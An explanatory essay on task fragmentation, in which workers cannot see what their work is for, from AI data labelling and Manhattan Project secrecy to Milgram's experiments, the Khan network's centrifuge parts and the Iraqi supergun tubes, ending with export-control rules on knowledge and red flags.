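# Task Fragmentation: When Workers Cannot See What Their Work Is For

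## What a worker can and cannot see of a job

Task fragmentation means dividing a job so that no worker sees enough of it to know what the whole is for. An employer can do this by cutting the work into very small pieces or by passing it through a long line of firms, and many jobs involve both. Ordinary division of labour is a broader practice and mostly harmless. A miller, for example, does one step in making bread but still knows that people will eat it. In a fragmented job, workers do not know the end use, meaning the purpose the finished product or result serves and whose purpose it is.

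Many people never learn how the things they make are used, and would not much care to. This matters when a worker would have refused the job had they known its purpose, and some critics argue that hiding the purpose takes that choice away. Four separate questions are easily confused: how much the worker knows, why they don't know the rest, whether they suspect anything, and what they would lose by refusing. One hypothetical job is enough to show how these questions differ.

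Data labellers mark images, sound or text by hand so that an AI system can learn from them. According to Fairwork (2025), a research project that assesses working conditions, the labelling company Appen has a reported workforce of over one million. Suppose that a woman at home opens a web page and finds 200 photographs of city streets, with an instruction to draw a box round each person. The pay is three cents a photograph and the time limit is two hours. She draws the boxes, sends the batch back and looks for another.

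### Who stands behind the photographs

Each photograph is a microtask, an online task that takes seconds or minutes and pays by the piece. The woman is a crowdworker, a person who does microtasks through an online platform, usually as a contractor. A platform is a company that uses software to match people with paid work and to manage that work. The International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers both online work and work at a particular place in one definition, so a delivery app counts as a platform, as does a labelling site.

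The requester is the person, company or program that posts a task and pays for it. Amazon defined a requester on Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for microtasks, as a company, an organisation or a person. The definition here adds programs because a program with an account and a budget can fill the same role. The client is the organisation that wants the result, which may be the requester or may be several contracts removed from it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools, send messages and spend money.

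The client who needs the work and the requester who posts it are often different parties. *Making Data Work Count (2023)* describes an annotation company, under the pseudonym Data Futures, whose head office won projects and passed them to annotation centres, where managers dealt with the clients. In the street-photograph job, a camera maker might hire such a company, which might then post the batch under its own name. A worker who looked up that name would learn nothing about cameras.

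### The instruction, the project and the end use

The worker knows her instruction completely, because she could not do the work otherwise. The project is what her boxes are used for, which here is training a detector, a program that finds people in pictures. The end use is who will run the detector and on whom. A carmaker could use it to brake for pedestrians, a shopping centre could count visitors, a police force could follow a march, and an army could fit it to a drone. All of them could want the same boxes, drawn the same way. A worker who knows the project can rule out some end uses but may still not know whether she objects to the work.

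In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that one action has many true descriptions, and that a person may know what they are doing under one description but not another. In her example, reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. *Anscombe's Intention* concludes that before blaming someone for an action, we need to ask whether they knew, or should have known, that the description that makes it blameworthy was true.

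Anscombe moved from one description to the next by asking "Why?". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a man at a pump, who moves his arm because he is pumping and pumps because he is refilling the house's water supply. The labeller can tell from her instruction why she is dragging the mouse, and she may guess why she is marking the people, but she has no information about why anyone would want a machine that finds people.

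The comparison with Anscombe's man is imperfect because he fills the water supply by himself, whereas the labeller adds a few hundred boxes to a collection that may hold millions. "Building a police camera" may therefore not describe what she is doing, even if a police camera is the result.

Annotators often cannot trace the purpose of their work very far. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and on 24 interviews. In one Sofia project, annotators outlined the damage on photographs of cars. The founder believed that the client worked for insurance companies and planned an app for reporting damage, though she was partly guessing. Ali, the annotator who briefed the others and checked their work, did not know the purpose. When the researchers asked him why the client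 wanted the pictures, he said, "I don't ask about this." The client's instructions normally contained everything the team needed.

Both companies recruit from poor or refugee communities, and many of the Sofia interviews took place in limited English, so some workers may have known more than they could express. Language cannot explain why the founder, who spoke excellent English, was also vague about the product.

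### Withheld, disguised or not yet decided

A client may know the end use and withhold it for ordinary commercial reasons. The client in the damaged-car project considered its labels a strategic advantage and asked Miceli and colleagues not to publish the details, and a firm with rivals has reason to keep its product plans off a public task page. The purpose can also be lost without anyone deciding to withhold it. Each firm in a chain gives the next one what it needs to do the work, which rarely includes the purpose, so after three or four handovers only the instruction is left.

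A worker who is told nothing about a job's purpose might at least wonder about it, but a pleasant, false explanation gives her a reason to stop. For example, a task page might say "Help make crossings safer for children" when the client sells crowd monitoring to police forces.

For some jobs, nobody has decided what the end use will be. The client may be collecting labelled street photographs to sell to any buyer, or may publish them for anyone to download. *Data and its (dis)contents (2020)*, a survey of how machine-learning researchers make and use datasets, describes altered copies circulating beyond the original creators' reach and concludes that it is nearly impossible to keep control of a dataset after an open release. *Datasheets for Datasets (2018)* proposes written questions for dataset creators, including what other tasks the data could serve and which it should not, but a later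 buyer can ignore even answers given in good faith.

The worrying uses of a person detector are plausible. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline (2023)* traced three decades of computer-vision research into later patents, covering more than 40,000 documents. When an institution's papers led to patents, most of those papers led to surveillance patents. The study later appeared in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's summary, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in a random subset of 100 papers and patents extracted data about humans, and papers tended to obscure this by describing people as "objects". These counts are better evidence of what the research made possible than of what anyone installed, since a patented system may never be built.

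It can be hard for a worker to tell whether a job's purpose is withheld, false or undecided, and asking will not reliably help. A client that is withholding the purpose will not answer, and one with a cover story will repeat it. An honest client that has not decided will say so, but a dishonest client that has decided could say the same. A true statement of purpose can also become false later, as the line about safer crossings might if the company failed two years on and somebody else bought the photographs. The worker would then have been wrong about what she was helping to make, although nobody had lied to her.

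### Not knowing, not asking and knowing

Now suppose that the street photographs are going to a police force that wants to track demonstrators, and that three people label them.

One worker gets twenty pictures, shuffled in with others from a dozen cities, and sees only streets. She is an unwitting participant, someone who helps bring about a result without knowing it.

Another worker gets 500 pictures and notices that they all show the same square, taken from the height of a lamp post on days when the crowd is carrying banners. These details are red flags, which are features of an order or task that should make the person receiving it ask about its end use. He thinks he can guess the answer but doesn't ask, because hearing it might oblige him to stop. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one strongly suspects.

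The last has a cousin at the labelling company, who told her. She knows.

The difference between the woman with twenty pictures and the man with 500 may have little to do with character. His batch was bigger and less mixed. Splitting work into smaller pieces and shuffling them removes red flags without anyone lying, whether the client meant to hide something or only wanted the job back faster.

An observer could not tell those two apart, because neither asks questions. Ali's remark in Sofia could have come from a man who preferred not to know, but photographs of dented cars gave him little to suspect, so he was more likely just getting on with his job. Not asking may also have commercial value. An intern at his company told Miceli and colleagues that clients would probably prefer an outsourcing firm that "doesn't ask too many questions". She was giving her own impression, while discussing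 a more sensitive project in which annotators drew a box round every face and recorded the person's sex, age and ethnicity.

A worker can also know what a job will do without wanting it to. Anscombe considered a man who pumps water into a house, knows it will poison the people inside, and says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. By her definition, this reply doesn't give the kind of reason that would make the poisoning intentional, though she then asked whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. Either way, he knows what he is taking part in. The labeller with the cousin could give the same reply about her boxes, and it wouldn't change what she knows about them.

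### Noticing and refusing

Workers need information to notice that a job serves a purpose they object to. To refuse the job, they also need another way to earn the money and some assurance that they will not be penalised. A worker can have the information without the freedom to refuse, or the reverse, and some ways of organising work increase one while reducing the other.

On Mechanical Turk, which stopped taking submissions on 30 September 2026 according to Amazon, workers picked tasks from a list. Amazon said they could see a task's title, description, reward and time limit before accepting it, and often a preview. These details gave little indication of what the work was for, but a worker who felt uneasy about a task could skip it and lose only the pay for that task. The annotators in Buenos Aires had more people to ask, because they worked in an office and could send questions through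 a team leader, and as far as the client if necessary. But they also had a regular job to lose, with a steady wage of 1.70 dollars an hour.

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. One worker had labelled satellite images and wondered what they were for. Another assumed that the work would be used in warfare and policing, and regretted doing it. Neither account mentions turning a task down. The survey gives some figures on what workers risk by refusing. Of those surveyed, 45% had no other job, and about 31% had been suspended, most of them without pay.

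Of the workers asked to sign a consent form for disturbing material, most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would be fired for refusing. One worker feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks. These refusals are about the material's effect on the worker, so they are only indirect evidence about objections to how the work will be used. The organisers recruited participants through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances.

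Confidentiality agreements affect both abilities. A labeller who has twenty pictures of a square could learn a lot from a colleague who has twenty more, but the agreement forbids and penalises that conversation. Tech Policy Press' *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* reports that when researchers asked data labellers and content moderators for interviews, 75 of 105 declined in Colombia and 68 of 110 in Kenya. The article attributes this to fear of the agreements. Some of those people may just not have wanted to give an interview, but refusals were common enough to suggest that workers in different places can piece together very little.

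Even if a worker is well informed and free to refuse, refusing may only change who does the work. If the labeller hands back the street photographs, the batch can go to someone who has noticed nothing.

International labour law has so far addressed other dangers. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the International Labour Organization adopted its platform-work Convention on 12 June 2026, the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work. The Convention calls on states to ensure that platform workers can leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their own life or health. Other articles oblige platforms to tell workers about pay, contract terms and the use of automated systems. None requires anyone to tell workers what their work will be used for, and the right to leave does not cover a labeller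 who fears for the people in the photographs.

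## Factories, wartime secrecy and obedience studies, 1776 to 1974

The first employers to divide work into very small steps did so to make goods more cheaply, not to keep secrets. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop, where one person drew out the wire, another straightened it, another cut it, and so on. In the passage, reproduced in AdamSmithWorks' *Book I, Chapter 1*, ten people working this way make upwards of 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought none of them could have made twenty a day alone and without training, and perhaps not even one.

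Smith gave three reasons for the gain: practice makes each worker quicker, nobody loses time switching tasks, and simple steps lead people to invent machines that help with them. His figures are more an illustration than a survey, since he took his inspiration from French texts (Peaucelle and Guthrie, 2011, *How Adam Smith Found Inspiration in French Texts on Pin Making*). Smith worried that a lifetime spent on a few simple operations would dull a person's mind, but everyone in such a workshop must have known what it made.

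### Buying only the skill each step needs

In 1832 Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating machines, pointed out a further saving that Smith had missed. If one person makes the whole pin, the employer must hire someone who can do the hardest step and pay them the same wage for the easy ones. An employer who divides the work can buy exactly the skill or strength that each step needs.

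Babbage's figures for English pin-making show how much an employer saved by giving some steps to lower-paid workers. A man who coated the pins with tin earned six shillings (72 pence) a day, and a woman who fixed the heads on earned 15 pence. The figures imply a twelve-hour day, so the man cost 6 pence an hour and the woman 1¼ pence. Fixing the heads on a pound of pins took four hours, which cost 5 pence if the woman did it and would have cost 24 pence if the man did. Across all the steps, a pound of pins took about 7.7 hours of labour and cost just under 13 pence. If the tinner had done every step at the same speed, it would have cost about 46 pence, so the saving came entirely from lower wages.

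Babbage treated the wages as a measure of skill, though the women and children in his table were probably also paid little because they had few other jobs open to them. Dividing a trade could narrow people's choices further. Babbage cited evidence given to a parliamentary committee that watchmaking had 102 branches, and that only the finisher, who put the parts together, could work in any branch but his own. The other workers knew they were making watches, but would have found it hard to leave.

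The same method worked for mental labour. In the 1790s the French government wanted a set of mathematical tables so large that Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge, realised he could not finish it in his lifetime. He found Smith's chapter on pins in a bookshop and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people turned these into numbers, and 60 to 80 more only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, yet Babbage reported that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. They didn't need to understand the work to do it, though Prony wasn't keeping anything from them.

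In manuscripts written in 1844, Karl Marx described workers under this system as alienated. Somebody else owned what they made and controlled their work, so neither the product nor the work felt like their own. A weaver could be alienated in this sense even while knowing who would wear the cloth. In *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, he listed the discipline that capital imposed on workers as one cause of cheaper goods, along with shared buildings and bulk purchases of raw materials.

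In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, argued that modern managers separate planning from doing. They collect the know-how that skilled workers used to hold, plan each job in an office, and hand back only instructions. Andrew Friedman, a labour economist, argued in 1977 that employers often get better results by leaving workers some discretion, so the process is less uniform than Braverman suggested. Braverman was mainly concerned with skill and control, but his account also helps to explain how workers can lose sight of what their work is for, because managers who already plan jobs in a separate office can keep the purpose to themselves with very little extra effort.

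### Need-to-know at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, deliberately limited what its workers knew. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, later described his rule as letting each person know everything they needed for their own job and nothing else. The rule covered suppliers too. According to Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, IBM did not know where its calculating machines were going and could not send anyone to assemble them, so three physicists started doing it themselves.

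At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from the much more common uranium-238. Many of the operators were young local women who watched meters at control panels and turned knobs to keep the readings in range. One of them, Gladys Owens, recalled a manager telling the trainees that he could teach them what to do but could not tell them what they were doing. He added only that God would have to have mercy on them if the enemy got there first. By her account, she did not understand her part in the project until about fifty years later, when she took a public tour of the plant and saw a photograph of herself. A woman in the Oak Ridge laundry described holding each clean uniform up to an instrument and sending it back if she heard clicking, which would have signaled a problem only to someone who knew what the instrument measured.

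The trainees could guess from the manager's warning that the work was for the war and that the enemy was attempting something similar. That was enough for a woman who objected to all war work to know she should leave, but not for one who would have objected only to a bomb that could destroy a city. Both accounts date from after the secret was out, which may have affected how the women remembered their earlier guesses.

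Scientists often had more of a choice. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that a colleague at Princeton told him the secret in order to recruit him. Feynman refused, went back to his thesis for about three minutes, thought about Hitler getting the bomb first, and changed his mind. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb programme. By then security officers had a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Rotblat could decide to leave because he knew what the project was for and what had changed.

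Secrecy also put the Oak Ridge workers in danger. According to Feynman, another physicist, Emilio Segrè, had to insist before the Army would let him visit the plant. He found staff wheeling a large container of uranium solution around, and they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at sustaining a chain reaction, so a far smaller amount in solution could have killed the people nearby.

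Feynman inspected the plant and found a further problem. Segrè had noticed a large number of boxes in one room, but not the boxes stacked on the other side of the wall. Someone working in either room could have followed a sensible limit and still been in danger, because the danger came from the two stacks together.

The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and the colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The plant's technical staff then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. This exception to the secrecy covered engineers and managers, who needed the physics to keep the plant safe, but the women at the panels were still not told what the uranium was for.

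### The computing group that learned the purpose

Feynman's better-known story is about Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. A group there used IBM punched-card machines to calculate what would happen during the explosion. Before the machines arrived, he and his colleagues tested the procedure with a room of women using desk calculators. One woman only multiplied, another only added, another only cubed, and they passed the cards along. This was much faster than having each woman do a whole calculation.

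The machine operators included young soldiers whom the Army had picked for their engineering ability. They punched numbers into cards without knowing what the numbers meant. Feynman wanted to tell them, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got special permission from the security staff. Feynman then gave a lecture on what they were calculating and why. "Complete transformation!" he recalled. The operators began working at night without supervision and inventing better methods. By his count, the group solved three problems in the nine months before the lecture and nine in the three months after, a ninefold increase in the rate.

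The speed-up seems to have been real. Archer, who dates the lecture to about April 1945, found that the group went from less than one problem a month to twelve between April and July. It is much harder to say how much the lecture contributed.

Archer attributes a major part of the gain to running as many as three problems at once, on cards of different colours, so that fewer machines stood idle. If the operators thought of this because they now cared about the work, it should count as an effect of telling them what the work was for. But Feynman says only that "we figured a way" to do it, and OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, credits the idea to him. He might have introduced it even if he had not given the lecture.

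Other things had also changed. Feynman had taken over in January 1945 from Stanley Frankel, who had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anybody. Better multiplying machines had come into use in November 1944. The operators, who had started with no experience of punched cards, had months of practice by then, and the first bomb test was approaching. There was no comparison group that remained unaware of the work's purpose.

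The lecture told the operators that they were helping to fight a war, but it also taught them what the numbers meant, for example that a higher pressure meant a bigger release of energy. The operators noticed that a mistake on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, so they could recalculate a small deck around the mistake while the main deck kept running. This trick, their cleverest, probably owed more to understanding the calculation than to knowing its purpose, since an operator could work it out without having any opinion about the war.

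Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who oversaw Oak Ridge, told a story that suggests the opposite. He arranged a production race between the women at the panels and the scientists who had developed the process, and the women won. Nichols said they won because they did what they had been trained to do, while the scientists kept stopping to find out why a dial had moved. Two conflicting anecdotes could not settle the question, and researchers later ran a controlled experiment with crowdworkers.

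### Reading out the words while someone else gives the shocks

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers that they were helping with a study of punishment and memory. In the standard version, the volunteer watched a man being strapped into a chair, went into the next room and tested him on pairs of words. For each wrong answer the volunteer had to press a switch that appeared to give a stronger shock, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks, but he complained, demanded to be let out, screamed and finally went silent. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram reports that 25 of the 40 people in his first experiment continued to the last switch.

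In another version, the volunteer only read out the word test while another actor pressed the switch. Of the 40 volunteers, 37 continued to the highest level. They said afterwards that the man at the switch was responsible.

Milgram connected this result to the division of labour, arguing that a person who sees only a small part of a situation cannot act without direction. But his 37 volunteers knew the important part, that the man was apparently receiving shocks and wanted to stop. They are more like the labeller whose cousin told her about the police than the one who saw twenty harmless streets. Milgram did lie to them about the study's purpose, but he told much the same lie in the standard version, so it cannot easily explain why more people continued in this one. The experiment therefore provides evidence about dividing an action between people, but little about hiding the action's purpose.

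A pilot study came somewhat closer to hiding the harm. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, reports that the volunteers could neither see nor hear the man, and nearly all of them went to the end. But they still believed, or had at least been told, that they were giving shocks. In another version of the experiment, two actors sitting beside the volunteer refused to go on, and 36 of 40 volunteers then refused as well.

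Critics have long doubted that the volunteers believed in the shocks. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), which draws on 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions, reports that most of the obedient volunteers said they had thought the man was not really being harmed. People who believed they had just given someone 450 volts would have an obvious motive to say this. But Milgram's own figure, that 80% later said the shocks were fully or probably real, combines people who were certain with people who were not.

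Russell describes other problems. The experimenter often departed from his script, and pressed one woman to continue 26 times. Milgram's book also omitted a version in which volunteers brought a friend or relative to sit in the chair, and only 15% of the volunteers finished. Still, other researchers who repeated the basic experiment have usually found similarly high rates of obedience.

A newer criticism is that "obedience" may be the wrong word. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy coded the original tapes of 136 sessions to check whether volunteers had followed the instructions for the memory test. As Robbins explains in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, the people who kept giving shocks had stopped following the full procedure. This casts doubt on the idea that they were faithfully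 carrying out a scientific task. But the sessions came from versions of the experiment close to the standard one, so the finding may not apply to the people who only read out the words.

Russell responds to doubts about whether volunteers believed the shocks were real by arguing that they did not need to be certain. Because of the wall between the rooms, a suspicious volunteer could not be sure the shocks were fake, so anyone who carried on was risking another person's safety. One man who had come with a friend told the experimenter that he didn't believe in the shocks. When the experimenter asked why he didn't just continue and finish, he said, "I can't take that chance."

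## Weapons buyers who split their orders, 1970s to 2026

A company can know as little as its workers do about what its products are for, and people buying parts for secret weapons have often relied on this. Many parts in a missile or a uranium plant are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A steel tube may be meant for a refinery or a gun, and the firm that makes it may be unable to tell which from the drawing. A buyer who orders such parts from ordinary firms doesn't have to tell anyone there what they are for.

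Order splitting means buying the parts of a sensitive item separately so that no supplier sees the whole. The buyer may also use an intermediary, usually a trading company that receives and forwards the goods, or name a false end user on the paperwork, a business that will never use them. Iraq spread its weapons programme across more than forty Western companies, according to History Today's *Hidden Assets*.

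Firms have some advantages over the women at the Oak Ridge control panels in working out what their work is for. They hold the contract and the customer's address, may employ engineers, and can ask a government department for advice. Those advantages made little difference at a factory in Malaysia, but at a forge in England they nearly exposed the plan two years early.

### Centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory

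Pakistan urgently wanted nuclear weapons after India tested one in May 1974. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist who led much of the work, bought equipment discreetly in Europe through middlemen, according to a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). He later used such contacts to sell nuclear technology. By early 2004 Pakistan had admitted that Khan sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea, the Taipei Times (2004) reported.

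Libya wanted gas centrifuges, machines that separate uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas very fast. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged for some of the parts to be made. He had got to know Khan while selling air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. In 2001 Tahir took a proposal to Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, a company with about 30 permanent staff that cut metal parts for cars and the oil industry. The staff understood that the new parts were for oil and gas customers in Dubai.

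Tahir also sent the factory a technical consultant, Urs Tinner, whose father was a Swiss engineer with alleged links to Khan going back to the 1980s. On Tinner's advice, SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, which was not on any control list, from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. SCOPE machined it into 14 kinds of component and sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or 3.4 million dollars at the time.

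In October 2003 the authorities at the Italian port of Taranto searched a ship called the BBC China and confiscated five containers on their way to Libya. The containers held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The police listed more than 25,000 aluminium parts in the boxes.

Managers opened the factory to journalists the following February to show that any contribution they had made was unwitting. Workers told the journalists they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Dawn reported that the company admitted making the parts but said it had not known where they would end up. The police accepted this and concluded that Tahir and Tinner had misled SCOPE, and that only those two knew of any arrangement to send the parts on to Libya. The logo on the boxes fits this conclusion, since a company that knew it was supplying a secret nuclear programme would probably have left its name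 off them.

Some of Tinner's habits look suspicious now. He took back his drawings whenever a component was finished, and many of the staff said he also erased the copies on the factory's computer. He told them he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. One delivery note named a company in Dubai, but he had the goods sent to a different company there. When he left in October 2003, two months after SCOPE's last shipment, he reportedly took the hard disk from his computer and his own personnel file.

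The police showed photographs of the seized parts to experts at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute. Even they found it difficult to confirm that the parts came from a centrifuge. The board thought that the parts could fit many industrial or household devices, and that nobody could identify the device without seeing much more of it.

The nuclear specialists' failure to identify the parts suggests that the machinists had very little chance of doing so, but it was weaker evidence than the police made it sound, because the specialists were working from photographs. The drawings would have given exact dimensions, which a centrifuge engineer might have recognised. The casings, molecular pumps and crash rings also each came to exactly 2,208, which suggests one of each for 2,208 machines. Anyone at the factory who saw those totals could have guessed that the parts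 belonged together, though not what the machine was.

There are reasons to be cautious about the police findings. The prime minister, who had ordered the investigation, was the father of the businessman who controlled SCOPE's parent group, according to Surf Wiki's *Scomi Precision Engineering nuclear scandal*. In 2009 the US State Department announced sanctions on the group's chief executive. Malaysiakini's *Japans nuclear trail leads to Malaysia* relays Japanese press reports that SCOPE bought a precision measuring instrument from a Japanese firm in 2001 and that international inspectors later found it at a Libyan nuclear site. This evidence leaves some doubt about what the company's leaders knew, but it is much weaker evidence about what the lathe operators knew.

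The police believed that some of the network's suppliers, mostly European firms that had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, knew their parts could be for centrifuges. Others had no idea, because similar parts are used in oil drilling and water treatment. Orders to the two kinds of firm could look the same to an outsider.

### Petrochemical pipe for Iraq

Gerald Bull, a weapons designer whose Space Research Corporation was based in Belgium, planned a gun for Iraq that was larger than any that British military experts had encountered. In 1988 his company asked Walter Somers, a forge at Halesowen in the English Midlands, to make two 605-millimetre steel tubes, one 6 metres long and the other 12.

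According to a Security Service note of July 1988, Walter Somers was suspicious, partly because Bull's company had not explained who the customer was or what the tubes were for. The note came to light during an inquiry under the judge Sir Richard Scott, which the British government set up in 1992 after a different prosecution over exports to Iraq collapsed. The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* (1996) reprints what Scott wrote about the gun.

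Rex Bayliss of Walter Somers took the firm's doubts to Sir Hal Miller, a Conservative MP. Miller told the inquiry that in June 1988 he alerted the trade department, the defence ministry and the intelligence services, and had to bully civil servants to get that far. When he reached an intelligence officer, the man replied, "This confirms everything we know," according to The Independent's *Supergun evidence withheld*. Miller later told Parliament that he had offered, on the firm's behalf, to withdraw from the contract, carry on with it, or complete it and let the authorities trace where the tubes went. Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, shows that he repeated the offer a year later.

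Few suppliers could have done more than Walter Somers. According to a minister's statement in Hansard (1992), the trade department asked the defence ministry for advice, and the ministry spoke to the firm and replied that it could not establish any military application. The trade department told the firm that it didn't need an export licence. Yet the Security Service note records that Bill Weir, a scientific officer at the defence ministry, had named gun barrels and pressure vessels among the likely uses. Scott wrote that if the ministry had reached that opinion, not telling the trade department was a serious omission.

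In July 1988 a second firm, Sheffield Forgemasters, asked the same department about exporting tubes to Iraq. It said they were for the polymerisation of polyethylene, a way of making plastic under very high pressure. The firm believed the tubes were for a petrochemical plant, and the orders carried the number of a real one. According to Hansard (1990), the British government had encouraged exporters to bid for work on that project. This made the explanation more convincing than an invented one, because anyone who checked the number would have found a real plant.

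The trade department dealt with the Forgemasters application alone, according to the John Major Archive's *PMQT Written Answers* (1990), and again decided no licence was necessary. At some stage Walter Somers also reported that someone had approached it about aiming equipment. Officials said they would refuse a licence for it, and took no further action because they saw no connection with any other order.

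Scott found that the trade department had made no written record of what Miller and Bayliss told it, or of the advice it gave Walter Somers, so its licensing officials could not connect the parts of the order that the buyer had placed with the two firms. Officials in three departments had also failed to use their system for exchanging information. He concluded that muddle had played a part, but that the failure "went further than mere muddle".

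David James, chairman of the company that owned Walter Somers, was the outsider who put the orders together. On a routine visit, he noticed three unusual pipes in a factory full of them. *Factory visit 'led to supergun discovery'* (Connett, 1993) reports that he told the inquiry one had a "thumping great muzzle like a strip-cartoon siege gun". Peter Mitchell, the managing director, said that the pipe was for an Iraqi petrochemical plant and that the authorities had cleared it. Officials had told the firm that it needed no licence, and others had taken that answer as a reason to stop worrying.

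James was not satisfied, made more inquiries and telephoned MI6, the foreign intelligence service. By his account, its officers were looking for an even bigger gun, and he found through banking contacts that Sheffield Forgemasters was making it. James had a good reason to make his role sound important, but the method is believable, because somebody who can see two firms' finances may notice a link that neither firm can see.

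On 10 April 1990 customs officers at Teesport detained eight tubes. Gordon Brown, speaking for the opposition, said 44 others had already gone to Iraq. Defence ministry experts examined the tubes and the related documents and decided they were parts of a gun. Two years earlier their colleagues had failed to establish a military use, but the government now knew of Bull's design and could compare the tubes with it. The Malaysian specialists similarly said they needed to know about the secret network before they could say what the parts were for.

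Nicholas Ridley, the trade secretary, told Parliament that the government had "recently" learned of the project in general terms. Scott found that the intelligence services had known since at least September 1989. He also criticised Ridley's statement for leaving out the warnings from Miller and Bayliss.

### What happened to the people who had handled the tubes

Customs charged Mitchell and Christopher Cowley, a metallurgist who had worked for Bull's company, with breaking export law. Miller said he would give evidence for them, and in November 1990 the prosecution withdrew the charges. Miller later accused the attorney general, Sir Patrick Mayhew, of urging him to keep his documents out of court, which Mayhew denied.

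The Herald reported a more ordinary reason for dropping the case, based on evidence to the inquiry. A government barrister had advised that the approaches to officials in 1988 made a jury unlikely to convict. *Advice on supergun 'ignored'* (Connett, 1994) reports that senior customs officials still wanted a trial, and that one argued dropping it would deal a "hammer blow" to customs' credibility. Mayhew refused. Mitchell was still charged, but having asked questions probably kept him from being tried.

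Paul Ashwell, a lorry driver, had even less to do with the contract. The Greek authorities detained him at the port of Patras with one of the pipes in his truck and charged him with importing a gun. That spring, *US Ambassador (London) telegram to Secretary of State Baker* reported that a British minister had said the government did not believe Ashwell had knowingly committed any offence. Ashwell could see that he was carrying a very large pipe, but even the company that forged it, which had its own engineers and access to the trade department, had thought it was for a plastics plant.

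### Rules based on what a supplier knows

Traditional export controls are lists of goods that need an export licence. This works badly for dual-use parts because the same tube can be harmless or dangerous depending on where it goes. Ridley told Parliament that exporters could send material for petrochemical works abroad without a licence, so a false statement of purpose was enough to take the gun tubes outside the controls.

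Catch-all controls deal with this by making the duty depend on the end use. An exporter may need a licence for an unlisted item if it knows that the customer will use it in, for example, a nuclear weapon. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* explains that in the United States such rules can reach even the general category of goods that are not individually listed. Malaysia had no such controls in 2003. Its nuclear licensing law did not cover SCOPE's parts, so a worried manager would have had no licence to apply for.

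Exporters often ask the customer to sign an end-use statement saying what the goods are for and who will use them. The statement discourages careless buyers and gives prosecutors evidence if it is false. But the customer writes it, and Tahir, who had already told SCOPE that the parts were for oil and gas, could have written the same thing on a form.

A rule that depends on what an exporter knows has to define knowledge, or firms would avoid finding out. The American definition covers positive knowledge, including substantial certainty that something will happen, and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. The "high probability" standard has been in the export rules since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, and the same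 idea appears in American law on foreign bribery.

This comes close to wilful blindness, like that of the labeller who chose not to ask about his 500 photographs. It does not cover someone who suspected nothing but should have. In 2004 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed adding a "reasonable person" test, based on what a sensible exporter in the same position would have realised. BIS did not adopt the change, so the test still depends mainly on what the actual exporter was aware of.

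BIS also publishes a list of red flags for exporters, which had 29 entries by January 2026. Some take no expertise to spot, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Others include a buyer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, a buyer who offers cash for something very expensive, and a shipment whose final destination is a freight forwarder. Another is an order for enough parts to service a hundred military systems when the exporter knows the country has two.

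Under the guidance, an exporter who sees no red flags can rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to check. If there is a red flag, the exporter has to ask about the end use, end user or destination, and then look at all the information again. If the answer explains the problem, the sale can go ahead. If worries remain, the exporter should drop the sale or put the facts to BIS and wait for a reply.

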